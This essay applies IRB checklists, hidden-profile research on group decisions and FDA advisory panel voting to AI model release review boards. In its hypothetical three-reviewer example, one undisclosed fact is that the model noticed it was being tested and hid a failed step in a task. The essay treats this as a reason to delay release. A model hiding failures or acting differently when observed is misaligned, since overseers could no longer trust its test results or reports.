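A review board should probably expect less from a checklist than a surgical team can. A checklist can reliably get the board to mention a subject, but the board still has to think it through. Many surgical items concern simple facts, such as whether this is the right patient, and a nurse who asks will usually get a reliable answer. But when a chair asks whether the board has weighed risk against benefit, everyone may say yes because they spent some time talking about risk.

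### How box-ticking sets in

A checklist meant to make a board discuss every criterion can easily end up replacing the discussion. The board keeps a form to prove that it considered each criterion. Members are busy, so staff fill it in, and the quickest way to do that is to copy text from the document under review. The board then receives a completed form and sees nothing left to discuss.

Harvard (2023) describes an accrediting body's concern about reviews of research on children and prisoners, for whom the board must decide on additional protections. Neither the minutes nor the checklists documented that the board had made these decisions for the particular study. In two studies of children and one of prisoners, staff had prepared the checklist by copying the justification from the researchers' protocol, so the completed forms contained only the applicants' case for approval.

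Lidz saw a similar problem in the recordings. Some boards had a checklist for vulnerable populations, yet nobody discussed why a study had excluded some of these groups. Rosenfeld warns that checking whether a board discussed each criterion can turn into a checklist that doesn't reflect real review. He still thinks boards should occasionally review past cases to confirm that members discussed the criteria that weren't straightforward.

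The design of the form can make copying harder. The *New Study Discussion Checklist* (2022) from UAMS, a medical university in Arkansas, lists specific questions under each criterion. One question under minimising risk is whether a different procedure, design or group of subjects would reduce the harm and still answer the scientific question. To answer that properly, somebody has to think of an alternative, which the applicants may not have supplied. But the only options on the form for each criterion are "Yes", "No" and "NA", so a hurried board could still complete it without discussing the questions.

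### A draft checklist for a release review

The checklist below adapts the IRB criteria to an AI release. Its last two questions have no counterpart in the Common Rule. Nobody has tested the checklist, and a company would have to adjust it to its own policy.

| Question | IRB criterion | What the secretary writes down |
|---|---|---|
| Could a narrower release or another safeguard reduce the risk and keep most of the benefit? | Minimising risk | The best alternative, and why the board chose or rejected it |
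| What good will the release do, and does that justify the remaining risk? | Comparing risks with benefits | The main benefit, and the cost of waiting a month |
| Who could come to harm without ever using the model? | Selecting subjects fairly | The group, and what protects it |
| Which users could the model harm most easily? | Protecting vulnerable subjects | The group, and any extra protection |
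| What would make the company restrict or withdraw the model? | Monitoring data for safety | The warning sign, who watches for it and who can act |
| Could the model behave worse in use than it did in the tests? | None | The test result that members trust least, and why |
| What worries any member that is not on this list? | None | Each worry, and who will look into it |

Two of the IRB criteria are missing because staff could handle them by checking the company's privacy protections against a standard list and settling the wording of the system card. The chair would review their work, and anything that changed a condition of release would go back to the board.

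Members should see the questions before the meeting. The chair and one other member could use the reports to mark which questions staff have already answered well and which remain open, much as Lidz's team did with the applications. The board could then spend its time on the open ones. If the chair first took out the list in the last ten minutes, the board would discover the gaps too late to do much about them. Giving all seven questions equal time would repeat the mistake in the earlier example.

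The board could refuse any answer that staff copied word for word from their own reports. It should mark each question as settled, needing a named action, or unresolved, and give a reason if it decides that a question doesn't apply. "Unresolved" has to be an acceptable answer, because if the chair needs seven settled questions before a launch can go ahead, the board will probably mark all seven as settled even if some aren't.

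A company could also check whether the list was working. Once or twice a year, someone who had not attended a review could read the reports the board received, list the gaps in them, and count how many the board had raised. This would be a small version of the 2012 study and would give the company a figure to compare with the IRBs' 61%. The check would require fuller minutes than many boards keep. Rosenfeld notes that worries about privacy and liability have led IRBs to record as little as they can, and an AI company preparing for lawsuits or a sale of shares would have similar worries.

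## Getting members to share what only they know

A checklist can get a board to discuss a subject, but a member who alone knows a relevant fact may still not mention it. Psychologists study this with a problem called a hidden profile, in which a group can identify the best option only if members share facts that no one else in the group knows.

Suppose three reviewers have to choose between releasing a model and delaying it. Eleven equally important facts bear on the choice. All three reviewers know four facts in favor of release: the model refuses most harmful requests, it scored below the company's thresholds, a customer trial went smoothly, and similar models are already on sale. They also all know one fact in favor of delay, which is that outside testers had only a week. Each reviewer knows two more facts in favor of delay that the others don't.

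| Who is weighing the facts | Facts for delay beyond the common one | Release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologist alone | Faulty questions lowered the virology score; an expert got a usable lab protocol from the model | 4 | 3 |
| Security engineer alone | A misuse filter failed for two days; the logs miss some traffic | 4 | 3 |
| Alignment researcher alone | The model often remarked that it was in a test; it hid a failed step in one task | 4 | 3 |
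| Board discussing only common facts | None | 4 | 1 |
| Board pooling everything | All six | 4 | 7 |

Each reviewer arrives leaning slightly towards release. If they discuss only what they all know, they hear four facts for release and one for delay, so they become more confident and approve the model. If they pooled everything they knew, they would have seven facts for delay and four for release. This can happen even when every reviewer is careful and honest. A real board wouldn't simply count facts, since the lab protocol alone might settle the matter, but it can consider only the facts its members mention.

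*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reports a well-known experiment in which students in groups of four chose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. One candidate had eight good points and the others had four each. When every member read the full descriptions, 15 of 18 groups (83%) chose the best candidate. When each member read only two of the best candidate's good points but all four of that candidate's bad points, 7 of 38 groups (18%) did, although the members of each group still had all the information between them. The researchers had warned everyone that other members of their group might know different things.

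Discussion did not correct the students' first impressions. In one version of the experiment, support for the best candidate fell from 25% of students before the discussion to 20% after it. Support for the rival whom the partial descriptions favored rose from 61% to 75%.

Later studies found the same bias. *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined 72 studies covering 4,795 groups. Groups spent more time on information all members already had than on information only some had, with a correlation of 0.69, where zero would mean equal time. The correlation was 0.86 for judgement tasks, which have no provable answer, and 0.62 for tasks that have one. The higher figure is more relevant to release decisions, which are judgement tasks, but it comes from only four studies.

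The kind of information groups discuss also matters. In the same meta-analysis, performance correlated 0.50 with how much unshared information groups discussed and 0.32 with how openly they talked in general. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about what they all knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. So a long and friendly discussion may do a board little good if members mostly repeat the report they have all read.

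### Why the facts stay hidden

Part of the bias is arithmetic. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that only one of them knows has a 30% chance of coming up. A fact that all three know has a 66% chance, because it goes unmentioned only if all three leave it out. On average, the board would hear 2.6 facts for release and 2.5 for delay, even though there are nearly twice as many facts for delay.

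Members also tend to argue for what they already prefer. Stasser and Titus suggest that facts supporting a preference come to mind more easily, and that people expect one another to speak up for their own choice. Suppose the reviewers all lean towards release, and have a 40% chance of mentioning each fact in its favor and a 20% chance of mentioning each fact against it. The board would then hear about 3.1 facts for release and 1.7 for delay.

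A first preference affects which facts people mention and how they judge new ones. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) found that people whose initial information was misleading mostly failed to find the right answer, because they judged information by whether it fitted their preference. In the example, the security engineer could report the two-day filter failure, and a colleague could dismiss it as a teething problem.

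Approval may play a part too. According to doc.surf's *Hidden profile*, an encyclopedia entry, listeners think better of a speaker who mentions facts they already know. That is plausible, because they can confirm a familiar fact but have to take an unfamiliar one on trust. If everyone knows the refusal rate is high, others will agree with a member who mentions it, but a member who alone knows the logs are incomplete may have to defend that claim.

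In *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch distinguish bias in what a group discusses from bias in how its members process what they hear. Getting more facts into the discussion may therefore not improve the decision.

### From students to expert boards

Most of these experiments used students, but *Quality of group decisions by board members* (Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues, 2021) tested 141 paid board members of Dutch non-profit organisations. In groups of three, they chose among candidates for a management job. Eight other board members who saw all the information had each picked the best candidate without difficulty. Of the 42 groups that reached a decision, only eight (19%) picked that candidate.

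The groups were fairly confident that they had chosen well, but their confidence wasn't clearly related to whether they had. In 35 groups, at least two members had preferred the same candidate beforehand, and 29 of those groups chose that candidate. This suggests that experience on boards doesn't protect people from the problem, and that members' satisfaction with a meeting is a poor measure of how well it went.

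These success rates don't show how often real boards go wrong. The researchers distributed the facts so that each person's share favored the wrong choice. On a real board, what one member knows may just as easily support what everyone already thinks, and nobody has measured how often it doesn't. The Dutch board members also had only half an hour and worked from memory, because the researchers had collected their information sheets. Safety board members can keep their reports in front of them, and Coffeng and colleagues cite research suggesting that this increases information sharing.

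Members of a safety board usually know one another, which may help them share what only they know, though the evidence is mixed. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups a crime to solve. When members held different clues, groups containing people who knew each other did best, whereas groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues. But Coffeng and colleagues cite other work that links familiarity to less sharing.

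Boards of specialists have another disadvantage. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that groups shared more information when their members were alike (a correlation of 0.22) and when more members could have reached the right answer alone (0.52). A board with a biologist, a security engineer and an alignment researcher may therefore share less than three biologists would, even though it has more to gain from sharing.

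### Who speaks on research ethics boards

Recordings of IRB meetings show that a few members do most of the talking. In *The Silent Majority*, Candilis, Lidz and colleagues (2012) studied meetings at eight leading American medical centers. The chair and the primary reviewers, who are assigned to read a study closely, contributed substantially, while other members said little. An earlier poster by Lidz and colleagues reported that other members joined in only "under unusual circumstances", and that medically trained reviewers played a much larger role than community members.

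The poster's interviews suggest how a gap can go unnoticed. One physician described summarising their own opinion and hoping that someone with more expertise would add to it. A reviewer said that when a study came from the National Institutes of Health, "a lot of really good minds have already looked at this". Members of an AI board could easily treat a Capabilities Report the same way, each assuming that somebody else had checked the part they found odd.

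Community members are the IRB members most likely to see a study differently from the scientists. Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012), in *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards*, found that community members were seldom primary reviewers and felt hesitant about the role. As secondary reviewers, they participated less than others did. They participated markedly more when they had no assigned role, mostly on what the consent form disclosed. A formal assignment may therefore not be enough to get a quiet member to speak, particularly if it requires technical knowledge they lack. Klitzman found that some community members felt unable to contribute, although their input was at times very important.

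How members justify an opinion also affects whether others accept it. The sociologist Laura Stark followed three IRBs for a year. In *The Curious Case of IRB Voting* (Stark, 2012), she describes members supporting their opinions with facts (such as a published failure rate), personal experience (such as a father who wouldn't understand the form), or professional experience with similar research subjects. Professional experience tended to persuade most. Deferring to it is reasonable when the expert's experience fits the case, but an AI board might accept a senior engineer's general impression over a junior tester's specific result.

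The boards Stark studied usually began with real disagreements and ended with unanimous votes. She told Inside Higher Ed that members mostly left with "genuine consensus", and the interviewer noted that the most jarring dissent Stark saw was an abstention. Genuine consensus suggests that members were honest, but it is little evidence that they heard all the facts, since the three reviewers in the worked example would also agree sincerely without hearing them all.

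A quiet member may have nothing to add. Rosenfeld notes that a lack of discussion can simply mean that a study is straightforward. He suggests reviewing minutes or recordings to see whether certain members are consistently missing from the discussion, and regularly asking members whether they feel heard. This is better than counting speakers at a single meeting, because a biologist may be right to say nothing about one routine update but probably isn't right to stay silent all year.

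### Written notes before the meeting

The value of asking members to write something beforehand depends on what they write and who reads it. In the 1985 experiment, students privately recorded their preference and listed everything they could remember about each candidate. The Dutch board members also wrote down their preference. Most groups in both studies still chose wrongly, because nobody used the notes in the discussion.

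The evidence for asking about facts is better. PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, summarising a 2004 review, reports that people told to recall relevant information before a meeting were more likely to mention facts that only they knew. A board could ask each member for two or three facts that the others may not have, and for the finding that would change their recommendation. If the three reviewers in the example did this and the chair circulated their answers, the board would have all six missing facts before anyone spoke.

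Written recommendations are riskier. A member who has put "release" in writing may feel committed to it, and members who see that most of their colleagues disagree with them may give way before the discussion starts. It seems safer to circulate the facts but show the recommendations only to the chair, who would then know whether the members disagreed and whom to ask about it.

People outside the board, such as the tester who had to rerun an evaluation, may have much of the unshared information in a release review. The chair should ask them for notes too.

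### Naming each member's expertise

PsyBlog also recommends making members aware of one another's expertise, which takes a chair almost no effort. If everyone knows that the security engineer is responsible for the filters, they know whom to ask, and the engineer is less likely to assume that somebody else will raise a problem.

The drawback is that a title also gives its holder authority. If professional experience is already what persuades people most, as Stark found, announcing who the expert is could lead others to stop questioning that person and discourage the biologist from mentioning a security problem. A chair could reduce this risk by asking each specialist what they are least sure of, then asking the others what they have noticed in that area. If an expert admits to not knowing why a score dropped, colleagues have a reason to speak.

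### A chair who speaks last

In *The Science of Meetings* (2017), an ethics journal's advice column, an IRB chair complains about new physicians with strong research backgrounds who readily say whether a study should be approved. Other members have begun to say they will go along with a study if "Dr. X" approves of it. The column warns that forceful early speakers can sway a board, and advises chairs to choose carefully who speaks first.

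The same reasoning supports having the chair hold back their opinion. Candilis and colleagues found that chairs already do much of the talking, and at OpenAI the chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes the group's final decision if members disagree. A member who hears the chair favor release in the first minute may see little point in raising a doubtful test result.

The advice that the chair speak last rests on observation and common sense, not on a trial. It also does little if members already know what the chair thinks. The chair may have important facts that the board needs early, so the chair should share those in writing along with everyone else's and save only the conclusion for the end. The same order makes sense for any other senior person in the room.

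### Appointed critics and real dissent

A devil's advocate is someone the group appoints to argue against the favored option. The evidence that this improves decisions is weak. Coffeng and colleagues cite a 2015 review that found no robust benefit from devil's advocates or several similar tools in hidden-profile tasks. They also mention one study of a similar procedure that found a small positive effect, but it included only 25 groups.

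In a related method, each member must represent one of the options. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues found in *Information sampling and group decision making* that groups using this method discussed more information, both shared and unshared, but according to Coffeng and colleagues, their decisions were no better. The Dutch study tried this method with some groups and gave others a sheet for listing each candidate's strengths and weaknesses. Three of the 21 groups with a procedure chose the best candidate, compared with five of the 21 without one. The numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit. But members who had used a procedure believed they had weighed the pros and cons better, so using one could give a board false confidence.

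Real disagreement has more support than appointed dissent. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) studied 135 groups of three and found that groups did better when members disagreed before the discussion. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong option hardly ever found the right one. Someone who believes an objection will probably keep pressing it after the first rebuttal, whereas an appointed dissenter can stop once they have raised it.

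Disagreement isn't always enough, though. Stasser and Titus set up some groups so that members were split between the two weaker candidates, and those groups did no better than the rest. All seven groups that succeeded with partial information happened to include at least two members who had preferred the best candidate from the start. In the Dutch study, none of the seven groups in which all three members disagreed chose correctly.

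A chair can look for sincere doubt when choosing members and reading their recommendations, but can't create it. If one of six members recommends delay, the chair could ask that person to present the case first and give them time to prepare. If nobody does, appointing a critic is still worth trying, provided the board doesn't treat this as proof that it has considered the other side. The critic would be more useful with access to the testers' notes, not just the report everyone else has read.

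### Imagining that the release has failed

In another method, often called a premortem, each member imagines that the company released the model and that something went badly wrong six months later, then writes down why. An advantage over a general call for objections is that members can describe a failure without opposing the release. The security engineer in the example might write that attackers got through while the filter was down, and the board would then learn that the filter had already failed for two days.

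There is little direct evidence that premortems help safety boards. They could plausibly reduce both kinds of bias, since they prompt members to recall facts against release and to take those facts seriously for a few minutes. But members may also produce vivid stories unsupported by anything they know. The chair should ask what evidence there is for each story and who could check it.

The exercise is also suited only to cases where the board's missing facts favor delay, but they might favor release. For example, the older model still in use may behave worse than the new one, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in OpenAI's tests. The board could therefore also spend a few minutes imagining that it had delayed the new model and regretted it.

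### Smaller boards

Federal rules require only five members on an IRB, though some surveys have found an average of 15 or more. Because most members said so little, Candilis and colleagues suggest that smaller boards might work equally well. A simple calculation partly supports this. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact known to all 15 is almost certain to come up, but a fact known to one member still has only a 30% chance. In an hour's meeting, each member of a five-person board also has twelve minutes to speak, compared with four minutes on a board of 15.

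However, their study measured who spoke, and a member who speaks once a year may prevent a serious mistake. A smaller board also starts with fewer facts. If the company in the example dropped the alignment researcher to save time, it would lose the evidence that the model recognised tests and hid a failure. A board of five or six might work better if it collected written notes from a larger group and invited someone to the meeting when a note needed explaining.

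### When everyone reports to the same leadership

The students in the experiments had nothing to lose by speaking, but the risk of speaking up matters a great deal inside a company. Members of the SAG, for example, depend on the company's leadership for reappointment. The nearest evidence comes from Klitzman's (2012) interviews with people involved with IRBs, reported in *From anonymity to “open doors”*. He notes that a reviewer low in the hierarchy may not want to offend superiors who could affect their future. One interviewee described a scientist new to the board who was appalled by a colleague's poorly planned study but unwilling to approach him about it outside the meeting, and the board "just kind of limped along with it".

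A board like this should rely mainly on methods that make raising problems part of everyone's job. Compulsory written notes are the most promising, because a member who has to list a fact against release isn't choosing to be difficult. A premortem helps for the same reason. Having the chair speak last also helps, but it may make little difference if members already know that the chief executive wants to launch.

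Anonymity would offer limited protection on a small board of specialists, because everyone can guess who found the fault in the virology questions. A safety board could keep its members' names from the product team, as IRBs sometimes hide reviewers' names from the researchers they judge, but the members would still know one another. It would help more if someone outside the members' reporting line collected the notes and passed on every factual point, so that a manager could not quietly drop one.

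Waiting for someone to dissent openly is the least suitable method for such a board, even though real dissent has the best experimental support. The company could get more dissent from people whose careers don't depend on the launch. The outside organisations now assessing OpenAI's safeguards could write down what they know before each review, and the chair could read their strongest objection aloud before asking employees for their views.

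## Taking the vote: evidence from FDA panels

The way a board votes can affect how much its members tell one another beforehand. The best evidence comes from the FDA's advisory committees, which changed their voting procedure in the summer of 2007 and have published full transcripts from before and after the change.

### A day at an FDA panel

The FDA decides many applications without outside advice and calls a panel for the hard ones, such as a drug with conflicting trial results. According to *Public and Oral Voting in FDA s’ Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010), a standard drug committee has 11 members, who serve for four years. One represents consumers, and another represents the drug industry and cannot vote. The FDA can invite extra specialists, so the number of voters usually ranges from 6 to 18 and may reach 30.

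Members receive briefing material from both the company and the FDA before the meeting. The meeting is open to the public and usually lasts all day. The company and the agency's staff each present their analysis, and members question them. People in the audience who have registered can also speak. Members then discuss two to six questions that the FDA wrote in advance, and vote on some or all of them. Typical questions are whether the drug works, whether it is safe, and whether its benefits outweigh its risks. About a month later, the FDA publishes a transcript of 300 to 500 pages.

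Until 2007, panel members voted one at a time. The chair picked a member to start, who gave their name, vote and reasons, and then the next member did the same. Since then, all members have voted at once, at first by raising their hands and from 2009 by pressing buttons. After the count, members state their votes for the record and can explain them. Panels were already voting this way by the beginning of August 2007, although the FDA's draft guidance on the procedure is dated November of that year (FDA, 2007).

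The FDA worried mainly about "momentum", meaning that later voters might follow earlier ones without realising it. It also worried that a comment during the vote could change what members were voting on. Wood, writing soon after the draft guidance appeared, noted that discussion continued during the vote under the old procedure. If the third voter said "yes, provided the company runs another trial", for example, the fourth might vote on that conditional version instead of the FDA's question. When members vote first and explain afterwards, they all answer the same question.

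The agency was also under political pressure. In February 2005 a panel narrowly supported two controversial painkillers, Vioxx and Bextra. Ten of its 32 members turned out to have financial ties to drug companies. The FDA tightened its conflict-of-interest rules at about the same time as it changed the voting, which makes it harder to separate the effects of the two reforms.

### What changed after the switch

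*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study in the journal Management Science, compares 563 panel meetings held between 1999 and 2016, at which members voted on 1,091 questions. Nearly 45% of votes were unanimous before the switch and about 26% afterwards. After adjusting for other differences between the meetings, such as the number of questions and the make-up of the panel, the estimated chance of a unanimous vote fell from 44.5% to 32.1%, about two-thirds of the raw drop.

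A panel ought to agree about a drug that plainly works, so fewer unanimous votes are not an improvement in themselves. More interestingly, members' speaking time in the discussions also became more equal, and their tone more positive. The share of questions that named another voting member rose slightly, from 8.0% to 9.9%, though the count could include a chair asking a named member for further comments.

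The researchers also measured how varied each discussion was. They used Word2Vec, a program that learns from a body of text which words have similar meanings, and trained it on all the transcripts. The program gave each word 100 coordinates, so that words with similar meanings lay close together. Each meeting then became a cloud of points, and the researchers calculated how widely the cloud spread in each of 100 perpendicular directions. They defined the meeting's information diversity as

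ln λ₁ + ln λ₂ + … + ln λ₁₀₀

where each λ is the variance in one direction, or the average squared distance from the center of the cloud. The sum rises with the cloud's volume.

Because the formula adds logarithms, a 3% increase in variance raises the score by the same amount in any direction, however small the variance was. A cloud with only two directions, with variances of 4 and 1, has a score of 1.39. If the variances change to 3.8 and 1.15, the score rises to 1.47, although the total variance falls from 5 to 4.95.

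Something similar happened at the FDA. After the switch, the adjusted score rose by 3.287, an average of about 3.3% per direction. The cloud shrank slightly in the five directions where it had been widest and grew slightly in 93 of the other 95. One interpretation is that panels spent a little less of their time on the usual subjects and a little more on a wide range of others.

A wider vocabulary doesn't necessarily mean more useful information, because a panel that went off topic would also score higher. The transcripts also include the reasons members gave after voting, which may account for some of the variety. But the measure's other results are sensible. Panels scored higher when their members came from more professions and when more of them had sat together before.

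### How the last few minutes affect the hours before

The researchers think the voting rule affects the discussion because panelists know the rule when the meeting opens. Suppose a heart specialist doesn't understand a statistical problem with a trial. Under the old rule, the specialist could keep quiet, wait for the statistician to vote and explain, and then vote the same way, avoiding the effort and possible embarrassment of asking a question. Under the new rule, the statistician's explanation comes too late to help, so the specialist has to ask during the discussion, and everyone else hears the answer.

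Simultaneous voting therefore gives members a selfish reason to draw out what only their colleagues know. Groups facing a hidden profile usually fail to do this. If this explanation is right, a chair who wants the benefit has to announce the rule before the discussion starts. A surprise sealed vote would make the votes more independent, but it would come too late to change the discussion.

According to the study, more varied discussion accounts for 52.5% of the fall in unanimity. This share is calculated in log-odds, where a probability *p* becomes ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Each extra point of information diversity lowered the log-odds of a unanimous vote by an estimated 0.083, so the 3.287-point rise in diversity lowered them by 0.273. The switch lowered them by a further 0.247 that diversity did not explain. The total fall was therefore 0.520, and 0.273 is 52.5% of that.

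The remaining 0.247 could be the effect of members no longer copying one another. It was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but its margin of error was about 0.45 either way, so copying may have had a large effect. The 52.5% estimate is also right only if nothing else made discussions more varied and votes more divided. A drug with an unusual mix of benefits and dangers could do both, and the FDA may have sent panels harder cases in later years. But the results were similar when the analysis covered only the three years on either side of the switch, and when it compared meetings with the same chair, which makes a gradual shift towards harder cases a less likely explanation.

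### Do later voters copy earlier ones?

Copying earlier votes, which economists call herding, can be reasonable for each voter and still be bad for the group. Imagine 11 panelists who vote in turn without discussion, each with a private judgement that has a 70% chance of being right. If the first two vote yes, the third should vote yes even with a private judgement of no, because two opinions outweigh one. Every later panelist is in the same position, so the panel ends up with a unanimous vote based on only two opinions.

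If members vote one at a time in this way, and those whose evidence is evenly balanced follow their own judgement, the majority is wrong about 16% of the time. If all 11 vote at once, it is wrong about 8% of the time. Real panels talk for hours before voting, so members already know much of what they would have learned from the early votes.

In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, Newham and Midjord (2019) estimated how much FDA panelists herded. According to a poster for the paper, their model has two types of panelist. "Expressive" panelists rely only on their own judgement, while "herd" panelists also consider the votes so far. The switch to simultaneous voting helped separate the two types, because it showed how panelists voted when they had no earlier votes to follow.

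Newham and Midjord estimate that around half of panelists were willing to vote against their own judgement if earlier votes pointed the other way, but that herding accounted for only 9% of sequential votes. The two figures are compatible because the first voter has nobody to copy, and a member who already agrees with the earlier votes doesn't need to override their own judgement. On a panel of 11, 9% is about one vote per question. That would seldom change the majority, but it could hide the only dissent by turning a 10 to 1 vote into a unanimous one.

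Switching from sequential to simultaneous voting does not remove the influence of those who speak first. In *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, Broniatowski and Magee analyzed votes with at least one dissenter from meetings of an FDA panel on heart and circulation devices between 1997 and 2005. Members whose seats gave them a later turn to speak were more likely to vote in the minority. The pattern was clear in meetings with sequential voting (*p* = 0.0058) and weaker but still statistically significant in those with simultaneous voting (*p* = 0.045).

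This looks like the opposite of herding, in which later speakers would join the majority. Early speakers may settle which issues the panel treats as important, so that later speakers who see things differently find their colleagues already persuaded. It is also possible that the FDA tends to seat certain kinds of members, such as invited specialists, where they speak late, and that these members would have dissented wherever they sat.

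The device panel evidently held some simultaneous votes before 2007, so the reform may have changed voting less sharply than the Management Science study assumes. If so, the study probably understates the effect of the voting rule, because some of its "before" meetings already used the new method.

### Did the panels make better decisions?

Among 215 drugs that a panel recommended and the FDA then approved, the researchers also counted those that left the market for safety or effectiveness reasons and those that later received a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious safety label. The last column of the table gives *z* from a test for a difference between two proportions. A *z* above about 2 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

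| What happened later | Sequential voting | Simultaneous voting | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the market | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) | 1.6 |
| First boxed warning | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) | 3.2 |
| Stronger boxed warning | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) | 0.5 |

The difference in withdrawals could easily be chance, because only 11 drugs were withdrawn. The fall in first boxed warnings is much harder to attribute to chance, but it may overstate the improvement. The FDA put a boxed warning on 39% of the earlier drugs at approval, and on 53% of the later ones. If the agency had become more willing to add warnings at approval, fewer dangerous drugs would have been left to get a first warning later.

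Adding the last two rows together avoids this problem. Of the 70 earlier drugs, 20 (29%) later received a new or stronger warning, compared with 20 of the 145 later drugs (14%). There is still a difference (*z* = 2.6), but the share roughly halved instead of falling by almost three-quarters.

Newer drugs have also had less time to show harm. The researchers tried to correct for this with a survival model, which accounts for how long each drug has been on the market. They found no clear change in withdrawals or in stronger warnings, but estimated that the rate of first boxed warnings had fallen by 94%. It's hard to believe that a voting rule could have such a large effect. The estimate was based on only 20 first warnings, and the model had more than a dozen control variables, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size.

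The study also had no control group, because every panel switched at once. Anything else that changed around 2007 could have contributed, including tighter conflict-of-interest rules and greater caution after the Vioxx scandal. The researchers adjusted for the value of members' conflicts, but not for every way the FDA might have changed. The agency decides when a drug needs a boxed warning, so its own habits affect the number of warnings.

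Panels recommended 67% of new drugs before the switch to simultaneous voting and 72% after it, so the drop in bad drugs they recommended did not come simply from rejecting more drugs. It is unknown whether they wrongly rejected fewer good drugs, because a drug that never reaches the market has no safety record. There is fairly good evidence that simultaneous voting improved the panels' discussions, and weaker evidence that it improved their decisions.

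### Open and secret votes

FDA panelists vote simultaneously, and each vote goes on the public record. Urfalino and Costa were surprised that nobody seemed to have considered a secret ballot, which would have worked just as well to keep members from influencing one another. One reason they suggest is that critics most feared panelists favoring the companies that paid them. A secret ballot would let a panelist do that undetected.

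Urfalino and Costa cite the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who generally preferred open voting because it makes voters answer to public opinion, but made an exception where it would leave them under the power of particular interests. An AI company's review board seems to fit the exception, because the public would not see the votes but the chief executive might. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee appoints the board's members.

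A company could send the chief executive the vote count and unsigned reasons, and let only the directors' safety committee see how each member voted. Members would still answer to that committee for their votes. But unsigned reasons, like anonymous notes, would only partly protect the members of a small board.

### Should panels vote at all?

As FDA commissioner, Robert Califf suggested that votes can be useful but that not every meeting needs one. A yes-or-no count leaves out members' conditions and doubts, and the result can depend on how the FDA words the question. The agency could learn more from a good discussion without a vote than from a nine-to-three vote with little explanation.

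Panelists overwhelmingly want to keep voting. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* reports that 87% of 30 current and former members gave voting the highest rating for importance. BioPharma Dive describes a larger survey of 400 members, 95% of whom wanted the FDA to keep asking voting questions. People who have a vote are likely to value it, so these surveys are weak evidence that votes improve the FDA's decisions. A better argument from the federation is that voting ensures the advice includes every member's view.

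The 2007 reform can't settle the dispute, because it replaced one kind of vote with another. But if members ask more questions when they know they'll have to vote without knowing how the others voted, a member who never has to vote would presumably ask fewer. That is a reason for concern about OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), whose rules don't require a vote.

The FDA usually does what its panels advise. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (2023) examined 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021 and found that the agency's action matched the panel's vote in 262 of 298 cases (88%). The FDA went against negative votes more often than positive ones. It approved 142 of the 147 new drugs that panels supported, but also 20 of the 60 that they opposed. The agency and the panel see much the same evidence and might have reached the same conclusion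 separately, so their agreement doesn't prove that the votes influenced the FDA.

The FDA seems to give more weight to unanimous advice. In the Management Science study, it followed 97.4% of unanimous recommendations and 81.8% of majority ones. Some of that gap must come from easier cases producing unanimous votes. Even so, a board that adopts sealed voting should expect more split votes, and a chief executive may find a 4-2 vote for delay easier to overrule than a 6-0 vote. The split vote still gives the chief executive better information if two members had real doubts about delaying.

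### FDA panels in 2026

The FDA's panels, called advisory committees, met 50 times in 2012 but only 18 times in each of 2020 and 2021. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the share of approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell from 55% in 2010 to 6% in 2021. Marty Makary, a later FDA commissioner, called the committees "bureaucratic, long, often conflicted, and very expensive" and preferred more spontaneous "expert panels". *The FDA Commissioner Is Missing the Point of Advisory Committees*, a reply by a participant in hundreds of committee meetings, argues that Makary's approach undermines the credibility of FDA decisions.

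Panels nevertheless voted on several prominent products in the summer of 2026. In June, one unanimously supported a Moderna flu vaccine that the FDA had declined to review earlier in the year (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). In July, another voted eight to six, with one abstention, to let pharmacies prepare medicines from two controversial peptides (RAPS, *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides*). FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest before that meeting.

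The most striking case was Replimune's melanoma treatment, which the FDA had rejected twice. The agency's scientists argued that the company had not clearly shown that the treatment worked. *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the panel disagreed with them by ten votes to three on 30 July. The FDA had approved the treatment by 6 August (Gardner, 2026, *Replimune rebounds to win FDA approval of melanoma drug*). Panel members had heard the company and the FDA's scientists argue opposite sides, whereas an AI review board normally reads reports only from the company that wants to release the model.

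The day before the Replimune vote, a panel voted nine to three that Capricor had not provided "substantial evidence" that its cell therapy worked for heart problems in people with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, according to Fidler (2026) in *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*. The FDA rejected the therapy in November, and Wu (2026) reports in *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy* that the agency accused the company of "serious data integrity violations". No voting procedure can protect a board from bad data that its members cannot check.

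On 30 September the FDA (2026) announced a nationwide search for new panel members and called the panels a "cornerstone" of its work. The agency therefore seems to want to keep them, but recruiting members doesn't commit it to holding more meetings or votes.

### What an AI board could copy

FDA panelists meet for a day, whereas the members of an AI company's board work together all year. The Management Science study suggests that members of such a group may risk more by dissenting, which could make simultaneous voting more valuable. But it also warns that permanent members may vote strategically, for instance to keep a colleague's support on a later issue. Nobody appears to have tested simultaneous voting on an AI review board.

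A sealed vote is the easiest practice to copy and would take only a few minutes. The chair would announce at the start that everyone, including the chair, will vote at the same time, and a secretary would collect the ballots before anyone saw a result.

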